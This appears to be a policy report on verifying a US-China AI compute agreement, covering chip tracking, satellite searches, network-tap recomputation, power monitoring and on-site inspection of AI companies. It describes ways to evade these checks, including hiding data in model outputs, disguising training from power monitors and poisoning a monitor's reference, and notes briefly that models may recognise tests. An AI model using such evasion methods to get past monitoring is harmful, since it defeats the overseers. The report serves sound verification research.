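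At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, seal the servers and put cameras at the exits. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as ensuring that declared chips do not leave. The tools are ordinary, and inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1% are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only 0.1% are missing, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits, provided the host has not tampered with them. The main gap is that inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about and may enter.

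A chip could also report its own location. Under this method, called location attestation, the chip or a small processor beside it holds a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way no other device can copy. Servers at known places send it a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

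If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server, and replies to several servers narrow the area. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

Attestation requires no site visits and may reveal only a chip's general location, which could make it acceptable at sites that would never admit a foreign inspector. It is also the least mature of these methods. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that it would probably need chips that are better protected against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Manufacturers would have to build the feature into new chips or add a processor to old ones, so many existing chips would not be covered at first. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would know that something had happened to it but not what.

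### Searching for undeclared data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because new training methods will let many separate sites train a model together. But inspectors cannot use records to find chips that were never recorded, so they have to look for physical signs of them.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre can be identified by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so this much cooling equipment on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets,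 and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Searching for this equipment by satellite requires nobody's permission, and researchers already use satellites to study data centres. In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a program to identify data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten take their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents from this one small study, and they acknowledge that more effort or better intelligence might find smaller sites. Satellite images do not show what kind of computers are inside, so inspectors can only use them to decide where to look next. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but still only of the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

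Electricity records can also help locate data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. Power companies already hold these records, but foreign inspectors would need the host country's cooperation to see them. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also have steady loads of that size. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of American businesses use about as much power. A site with its own generators does not appear in the power company's records at all. Still, a building that looks ordinary from above may use a suspicious amount of electricity, so combining electricity records with overhead imagery narrows the list more than either does alone.

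Listening devices and seismic sensors can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Extending the search to small sites would mean examining many innocent businesses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 methods of checking by their rough benefits and drawbacks, including loss of privacy.

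The table shows what a hidden cluster of each size could do if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as assumed earlier for the 16-chip rule.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | From outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much like a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
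| 10,000 | 10 MW | A small building with very large cooling equipment | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large data centre, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |

Inspectors must be able to find smaller sites if the limit they are enforcing is stricter. Four of the eight proposals cap the compute used for training, at levels from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁷. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so satellites alone would give fairly good protection. The same cluster would reach 10²⁴ in three days. A loose limit is easier to police at first, but it permits increasingly dangerous models as training methods improve.

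All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is hiding them, inspectors cannot rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say this is uncertain because outsiders do not know what intelligence agencies can detect. Informers may also expose a site that instruments have missed.

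### Smuggling and remote access

American export controls give a rough idea of how well governments track chips today. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 of them, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024, and says that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled in during three months of 2025. If each chip was roughly equal to an H100, the 2024 total is about 0.7% of all the capacity that suppliers had sold by the end of 2025.

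The trade in restricted Nvidia chips has continued. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified three likely routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion importer that American officials were already examining. Kondi, who works for the research organisation C4ADS, pieced these together from Chinese government records, trade data and company records. It is encouraging that an outsider could do this, but the chips had probably arrived by then, and knowing the routes does not show where the chips are now.

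Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how an agreement would work. China has never promised to keep American chips out, so its customs officers have little reason to stop them. Under an agreement, both governments would have to police their own imports, which should make private smuggling harder. But a government that decided to cheat could use its customs service and military bases to help, which no smuggler has been able to do.

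A company can also use a restricted chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as one of the easiest ways around the controls. Congress was then considering a bill that would have brought some of this access under export law and required cloud companies to check who their customers were. An American rule that took effect in November 2026 now requires a licence for some remote use. Renting is a smaller problem for an agreement than smuggling, since the chip stays in a building that inspectors can visit. Inspectors would need the checks on chip use to find out who was using it and for what.

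The United States has decided to allow exports to China of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the licence conditions will be hard to audit and enforce. Yet legal sales could help a future register, because they leave a record of the buyer's name and the chip's serial number, which smuggling may not. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as facing a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between.

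### What a small hidden share could do

Plan A is much more optimistic than the present record would suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the United States and China, working together, could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. The agreement would not require the search to reach that figure. The remaining 1.5% would amount to less than a third of the million or so H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten think public information may leave unaccounted for.

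Even this small remainder is a lot of compute. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 300,000. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁵ seconds ≈ 10 days

That run would be a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, which the same chips would pass in less than two and a half hours. These times depend on how well the chips perform. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its maximum speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. The example assumes about a fifth of that speed, so a developer who trained efficiently in 8-bit could finish in half the time.

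The stock of AI chips was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it has grown since. Plan A's scenario assumes about 200 million at the start of 2029. Growth at a constant rate between the two figures would give about 43 million at the end of 2026. On this rough estimate, a hidden 1.5% would now be about 650,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the run in four or five days. If the tracking rate stays the same, a violator could therefore finish the run faster each year that the stock grows.

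A cheating project would also have to control all the hidden chips, but many would probably be scattered among small owners with no plan to break the agreement. At a single site, 300,000 H100s would draw about 300 megawatts, far above the level at which satellite detection works well. Spreading them over thirty or more smaller sites would make each site harder to spot, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data, which could slow training. The project would also need training data, engineers who keep the secret, and enough spare chips to replace those that fail, all without an informer revealing it or an intelligence agency noticing.

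Finishing a training run might not give a hidden project a decisive lead either. Developers use much of their compute on experiments, and the monitored chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to one. For these reasons, Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, even though it could complete a very large training run in days. The estimate depends heavily on how many new methods reach the hidden project from outside. If the project could copy the best ones as soon as the monitored companies found them, it would need much less compute of its own.

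The same tracking percentage would leave many more chips hidden in the United States than in China. If 98.5% of China's 1.1 million known H100-equivalents were tracked, about 17,000 would remain hidden, and they would take nearly six months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If American companies own 15 million, 225,000 would remain hidden, and they could do it in 13 days. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask for more thorough tracking in the United States than Washington needs in China, unless American officials suspected that China had many more chips than the public figures show.

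## Checking what declared chips are doing

A register can show that a chip is in a particular building, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives three examples of what an owner might have to prove: that the chips only run models and don't train them, that the model they run has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm both that the work an owner declares obeys the rules and that the same chips are doing no other work.

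Letting inspectors read everything on the machines might settle both questions, but it would expose model weights, code and customers' data to a rival. Engineers are therefore looking for checks that give the inspector a reliable yes or no and very little else.

### Recording and recomputing the work

One scheme uses recomputation, or rerunning a recorded piece of work to check that it was what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the recording equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft for MIRI) describes a complete system that includes similar equipment.

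The owner first declares each job, including the model, code and data. Engineers fit a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, to every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that would change if the traffic were altered. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the hash. Inspectors receive only the hashes and the times they arrived, while the owner has to store the traffic.

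If the owner alters the stored data after its hash has left the building, the two will no longer match. Inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must send the data behind them to a separate facility that both sides trust. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If the owner secretly used a different model, the outputs should differ. Other programs can test whether the work was allowed, and the inspectors learn only whether it passed.

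To prove that a data centre runs only an approved model, the owner also commits to a hash of that model's weights. The facility can then confirm that the weights behind the recorded answers are the ones that passed the agreed tests. Training needs a slightly different check, because each step changes the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one for customers who pay a company to adapt a model. The checker loads the model as it was at the start of a block of training, repeats the block, and compares the result with the model recorded at the end.

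The taps could be compromised, but neither side has to trust them completely. A passive splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the owner a copy of the signal, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaving. To stop the owner from hiding messages in spare fields of the network traffic or in the timing of packets, the equipment overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Each side commits to its own random number before seeing the other's, and the equipment combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

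### How many samples are enough

Suppose inspectors check a random share p of all recorded segments of work, and k segments contain forbidden work. The chance that every forbidden segment escapes is:

chance of escape = (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 300, the chance of missing every forbidden segment is about 5%. With only 30 forbidden segments it is 74%, so sampling catches large violations much more reliably than small ones. Cankaya and colleagues instead start with the number of checks. If an owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, however many records there are.

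A training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about three days, or about 400 ten-minute segments. Checking 1% of segments would miss the run only about 2% of the time. To recompute 1% of the work of 100,000 chips, the trusted facility would need about 1,000 similar chips, worth about $30 million at 2025 prices.

Finer records would reduce the amount of checking needed. If each eight-chip server had its own record, the same run would fill about half a million segments, and inspectors could check one segment in 100,000 and have a more than 99% chance of catching it. But to repeat one server's work, the facility would need everything that server received from the others, so taps would have to record the traffic inside the data centre as well as at its edge.

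### What the formula takes for granted

The most important assumption is that all work leaves a record, but taps at the edge record only what enters and leaves, so they would miss a forbidden training run that stayed inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and aim to stop the owner from getting the results out. That is useful while an agreement lasts, but a state could train a model in secret and remove it on the day it withdraws. Radio signals, power cables and heat could also carry information past the taps, so somebody has to watch the building too.

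Taps inside the data centre would make secret work much harder, because large training runs depend on constant traffic between chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the data centre's edge would cost less than 0.01% of its price, and optical taps inside it roughly 0.2–1.5%. The internal traffic is too heavy to record in full, so these taps would have to sample it. Glass fibre is fairly easy to tap, and the German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record trades. Tapping the short copper links within racks is much harder because it requires electronics that read and resend the signal, which would take help from manufacturers and at least a year of preparation.

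The formula also assumes that recomputing a forbidden segment reveals the violation. Two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, and a tiny difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, treats the comparison as a statistical test. The checker uses the same model, settings and random seed, and tests whether the differences look like ordinary rounding or like a different model, lower-precision arithmetic or changed settings.

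Any tolerance for rounding lets the owner hide some data in a model's outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 17 bits if nobody checks. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough for an owner who controlled all the outputs to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures to send signals would leak only about a kilobit a day. The researchers call hidden data in model outputs the main remaining problem. It may be solvable, since DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Owners would have to adopt such software and record how they grouped and processed requests.

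Even a perfect match proves only that the owner described the work truthfully. Checking whether the work was allowed is a separate task, and it is harder when the rule concerns research, because a program in the trusted facility would have to recognise forbidden research in the recorded conversations. Baker and colleagues also stress that a rule may fail to reduce the danger even if inspectors can check compliance perfectly.

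Finally, owners must not be able to predict which segments inspectors will choose, and a missing record must count as a failed check. Otherwise an owner could blame a broken disk whenever inspectors picked a segment that would reveal a violation.

### A facility that both sides trust

Recomputation moves the trade-off between transparency and security from the owner's data centre to the trusted facility, which would receive weights, code and private data from both countries. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the computers there, either to steal secrets or to make forbidden work pass the check. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

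Inspecting the chips beforehand may not be enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method can rule out sabotage by a highly capable state during design or manufacture. Changes might be hidden in the chemical treatment of the silicon, and nobody could repair them after delivery. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* outlines a workaround in which the inspecting state could supply chips that only it trusts, as long as the owner of the data can watch every signal that leaves the facility. Both sides would still have to be sure that signals can't leave the building by an unmonitored route.

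It might help if American and Chinese specialists built the facility together, much as American and Soviet specialists prepared the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, similarly recommends that the two countries consider research on verification that both can trust.

A zero-knowledge proof could in theory make the facility unnecessary. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the data. Cankaya's draft keeps it as a fallback. One weakness is that a "hollow" model can pass some of these proofs with little computation, according to work by Gong and colleagues cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

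### Secure hardware

Chips could supply some of the evidence themselves. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a hash of the program with its private key, and an inspector can check remotely that the hash belongs to an approved program. Baker and colleagues think such built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin for error. But the private key is as much a weak point here as in location attestation, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. A state might also distrust any chip designed by a rival, however well the protection worked.

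Chips could also count their own operations, which would directly enforce a compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops essential circuits when an authorised allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but each would be physically exposed.
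- A separate guarantee processor, which watches the instructions and data going in and out of the chip from inside a tamper-proof case. It is easier to protect, but the whole system depends on it.
- The performance counters that H100s already contain. These are the cheapest option but the weakest, because engineers designed them for finding faults and the owner can reach them through the chip's own software.

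Ansari considers this kind of metering plausible but says no working prototype exists. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips, so governments would not have to wait for owners to replace their hardware.

### Limiting the links between chips

A simpler approach is to make large training runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting small groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with everything outside. The chips could still answer users, because answers are short pieces of text, but large training runs would be difficult because chips that train a model together must keep sending each other updates to its weights. Inspectors could enforce the limit with modest changes to existing equipment and without seeing any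 code.

Training requires far more traffic than generating text. If each of the 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the group would send about one megabyte a second. An update to a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes and would take 23 days over a link of that speed. Chips in an ordinary large training run exchange updates about once a second. Real connections need extra capacity for addressing and packaging data, but even a link fifty times faster would take 11 hours per update.

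Such limits would not stop a group from training on its own. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 128 chips would take about three weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of existing models, and more than seven months to reach 10²⁴. Researchers are also finding ways to train across distant sites with fewer and smaller updates, which would gradually weaken the limit. Slow links also would not prevent a company from using its existing models for forbidden research, since that mostly involves text. The method is therefore best suited to keeping data centres from joining a very large training run.

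### Measuring power

An outside sensor can measure a chip's electricity use without relying on the owner's software. In 2026 researchers tested whether these readings could show what kind of work a chip is doing and how much.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 models in training and use, along with 25 non-AI tasks. From five seconds of readings, their program distinguished training from model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the weights, a step that depends mainly on memory speed and draws less power than the steps around it.

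The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen them before. For the fourth, the researchers trained only a small add-on to the model and scattered the updates among ordinary use. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but recovered to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power. An owner who knew about the rule might find a better disguise.

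Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor on the pattern of supply current during declared work, rather than during forbidden training, and had it raise an alarm at any other pattern. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

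The same experiments showed that if the owner secretly trains while inspectors are recording the reference pattern, the monitor learns to accept training. Adding just 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of disguised run completely. It raised no extra alarms and still recognised undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors would need to control how they record the reference and test the monitor with well-disguised training. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

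A meter on each chip may also be impractical in a large data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for the whole facility. During large training runs the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises greatly varied the amount of work in each step and hid up to 73% of the recordings. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. These figures still need testing in a real data centre, where other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

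Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple energy account:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter gives only the total, and the energy per operation varies a great deal. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. Even when the inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, it could cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An owner could do the declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each:

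(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations for each declared one

The hidden work must also fit into the chip's spare time. In the worst case, when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in that period with 16-bit numbers. The figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. A real cheat may not be able to reach this upper limit, but the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity in an experiment. If the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as secret frontier training probably would, the upper limit would be 66%.

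Recomputation means running the declared work again to measure how much energy it should have taken. If inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, this lowers the upper limit from 116% to 34%. Further conditions, including the assumption that the hidden work resembles two particular tests, lower it to 5.9%. But inspectors have no usable way to check the clock speed yet, and without it recomputation barely improves on the meter alone. At present, power readings can support a suspicion that somebody is training a model, but they cannot show that nearly all of a chip's capacity went to declared work.

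### Proving that memory is empty

Inspectors may also want proof that an owner has erased a computer's memory, so that no secret model survives from one inspection to the next. One method is to fill the memory with random data and then check that all of it is there, which leaves no room for anything else. This could help against a state that secretly trains a model and keeps it in memory until the state leaves the agreement.

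The main obstacle is time. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey of Amodo, estimates that a full wipe of a computer with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, because its disks are slow to write. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes. With one wipe a month, the full version would take up about 3% of the computer's working time and the short version 0.1%. The short version is only safe if inspectors have removed the disks or can check them in another way, because a model would easily fit on them.

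### How close the tools are to use

| Tool | Stage reached | Main obstacle between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack | Hidden data in outputs, and the lack of a trusted facility |
| Network taps | Parts are on sale, and a secure design exists on paper | Nobody has tested the whole design against attack |
| Signed reports from chips | Available on some Nvidia chips | A government might extract the keys or distrust the maker |
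| Limits on links | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Small groups can still train, and training needs less traffic over time |
| Power measurement | Laboratory tests on single chips, and simulations of a data centre | Poor at measuring how much work is hidden |
| Memory erasure | Early timing experiments | Slow disks |

None of these tools is ready to verify an agreement between rivals without help from inspectors and intelligence gathering. Most of what works today relies on the chips' owner being honest. For example, Ansari cites programs that identify AI training with 95% accuracy from data that cloud companies already collect, but notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

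Two pilots are trying to close this gap. Amodo is combining network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200s, and in *Network Traffic Hashing* it has begun measuring how fast ordinary processors and specialised network cards can hash traffic. The startup Lucid Computing is putting verification equipment on two servers in a European research cluster, each with eight H100s. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the host institute will choose and run the attacks without showing Lucid the test plan beforehand. Such attacks matter because researchers found the most important weaknesses in the power experiments only when they tried to cheat. The partners agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. Both pilots are tiny compared with a frontier data centre, and success would leave the problems of scale unsolved.

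Estimates of how long verification tools will take to develop vary by tool. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after "five years of serious effort". Their preferred route requires special-purpose monitoring equipment in data centres and a facility that both sides have verified. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including fast progress in training methods, training spread over many small sites, and secret military work on the same chips. Elsewhere they write of "a few years", so the five-year figure is better read as a cautious allowance than a forecast.

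Baker and colleagues published their study, which drew on 18 expert interviews, in the same month. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expected that states could get around both the on-chip and the external equipment until research had progressed substantially. They therefore proposed combining several independent methods, including three that rely on staff and intelligence agencies and need less preparation. Baker's later work with Kimpson supports this caution by showing how little can be proved with a power meter alone.

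Ansari compared 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that the ones treaties most need are the least developed. The longest delay comes from building new functions into the chips. Ansari estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Work begun in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that more countries may be making advanced chips by then, which would make it harder to require the feature everywhere.

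Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be perfectly secure as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has interfered with it, as they can with the IAEA's seals on nuclear material. External taps and sensors could also be ready sooner than new chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need only a few months to build a demonstration of their recording device, although testing it against a determined state and installing it across whole data centres would take longer.

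## Inspecting companies and research

Counting every chip in the world would not be enough to restrict AI development, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research. Scher cites Barnett, who in 2025 traced the methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days at the speed assumed earlier. The MIRI draft would let anyone own 16 such chips unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster this small.

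However, a secret team could not complete its research on a small cluster. Engineers report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods work differently at different scales. The team would need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at large scale, and those chips would make it easier to detect. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of compute slows research.

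Research also takes rare skills. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people may be able to advance frontier AI, and guesses that a criminal ban would cut the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Better methods now cut the compute needed to match a given model by two-thirds each year. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, they would cut it by only about a tenth each year. Four years after signing, 16 H100s would then need about three years to match a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train at signing, instead of the 22 days calculated earlier. So a research ban could keep the chip limits useful for much longer, if people still did most of the research.

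Violators of an agreement may not need human scientists for long. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator will need only chips and a capable model, and a model is far easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. However, governments can monitor AI systems closely without raising the legal and moral objections that apply to monitoring people.

### What inspectors would see inside a company

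*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" ("lab" here means an AI company), in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies and data centres. They could examine equipment, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security does, but could not change anything.

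Most of the monitoring equipment is already in place. To keep track of compute, companies log the jobs their staff submit. Most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to Choussat and Khoja. No inspector could read all of this, so AI agents would search it and pass suspicious items to a person.

The two researchers, who work at the Center for AI Safety, mainly have two kinds of restriction in mind. One is a limit on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and find out whether those jobs were meant to make models more capable. They could also cap how long agents work unsupervised, monitor how much compute the company uses to run models for itself, and make sure that no AI system starts a training run.

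The other restriction is on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Inspectors could measure how much a model had improved and check which skills the training data targeted. Governments might, for example, allow work on medicine or resistance to misuse while forbidding work on general computer skills.

Rules about research depend on judging what the work is for, and people can do this better than the instruments described in the previous section. A power meter may show that a chip is training a model, but an inspector who can read the project plan and talk to the engineer has some chance of learning what the training is for.

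The weakness is that inspectors would rely on the host's own records. Companies normally have no reason to falsify logs they keep for their own purposes, but one helping its government to cheat would. It could run the forbidden project on a separate system, or keep the people involved off the usual message channels. Inspectors would need independent figures to compare with the logs, such as chip counts and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents to search its files, but a rival would have little reason to trust an agent the suspect had built.

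Inspectors also can't enter a building they don't know about. Choussat and Khoja expect suppliers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to expose large hidden projects, but Koopmanschap and Barten would not promise as much.

### What the host gives away

A foreign inspector with this access would learn the company's training methods, its plans and probably some of its customers' business. But Choussat and Khoja argue that the host would lose little, because states can already steal these secrets. Staff move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on office chat systems. A foreign government can bribe or threaten an employee, break into the network, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery.

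They give no cases or figures, but part of the claim is plausible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also judges that corporate security would probably not withstand a well-resourced state, and notes that an important training method may be a small piece of knowledge that is hard to protect. But it adds that stolen methods might be out of date by the time a rival uses them.

Anthropic evidently does not regard its secrets as already lost. A British House of Commons committee asked the company for the full version of METR's November assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. A company that won't show such material to the parliament of a friendly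 democracy is unlikely to volunteer it to Chinese officials. This does not prove Choussat and Khoja wrong, since Anthropic may be worried about competitors who don't employ spies.

Whole-lab inspection would also reveal more than spying does. Spies collect fragments, late and at some risk, and cannot be sure what they have missed. An inspector would have a complete and continuous view, including of how the company protects itself. Choussat and Khoja write in the same essay that states could slow a rival by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. An inspector who could see what the head of security sees would know where to aim such an attack.

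The loss would also be uneven, because the country with better methods, at present probably the United States, would reveal more. How much this matters depends on whether the agreement lasts. While both countries obey a halt, neither can make much use of the other's training methods, but if the halt collapses, the country that was behind will resume development much closer to the leader.

Inspectors could also leak secrets accidentally. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March they stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. An international inspectorate holding the secrets of every leading company would be a much more attractive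 target.

### Checking research without reading everything

Scher looks for methods that reveal less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* sorts its 28 methods into four groups: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for checking declared companies and researchers, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. The methods in each group are listed from most to least promising.

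Scher ranks automated code review first among the methods for inspecting declared companies, and full-time human auditors second. In automated review, an AI system would screen all the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and would report to inspectors only that a particular file appeared to contain, for example, a new training algorithm. A person would look at the material only after such an alert. Full-time auditors have a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

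| Method | What it could catch | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | New training methods at a declared company | Inspectors must be sure that all the code goes through it and that nobody has fooled the reviewing AI |
| Screening what people ask models and what the models answer | AI systems doing banned research | Users can disguise the work, or move it to a few hidden chips |
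| Reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips | A secret project that borrows a large data centre to scale up its discoveries | It cannot catch a project that also trains in secret |
| Testing models for unexplained improvement | Progress that nobody declared | Models may recognise a test, and the secret ones never take it |
| Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions | A company whose staff are unwilling to lie together | A competent state can arrange the signatures |

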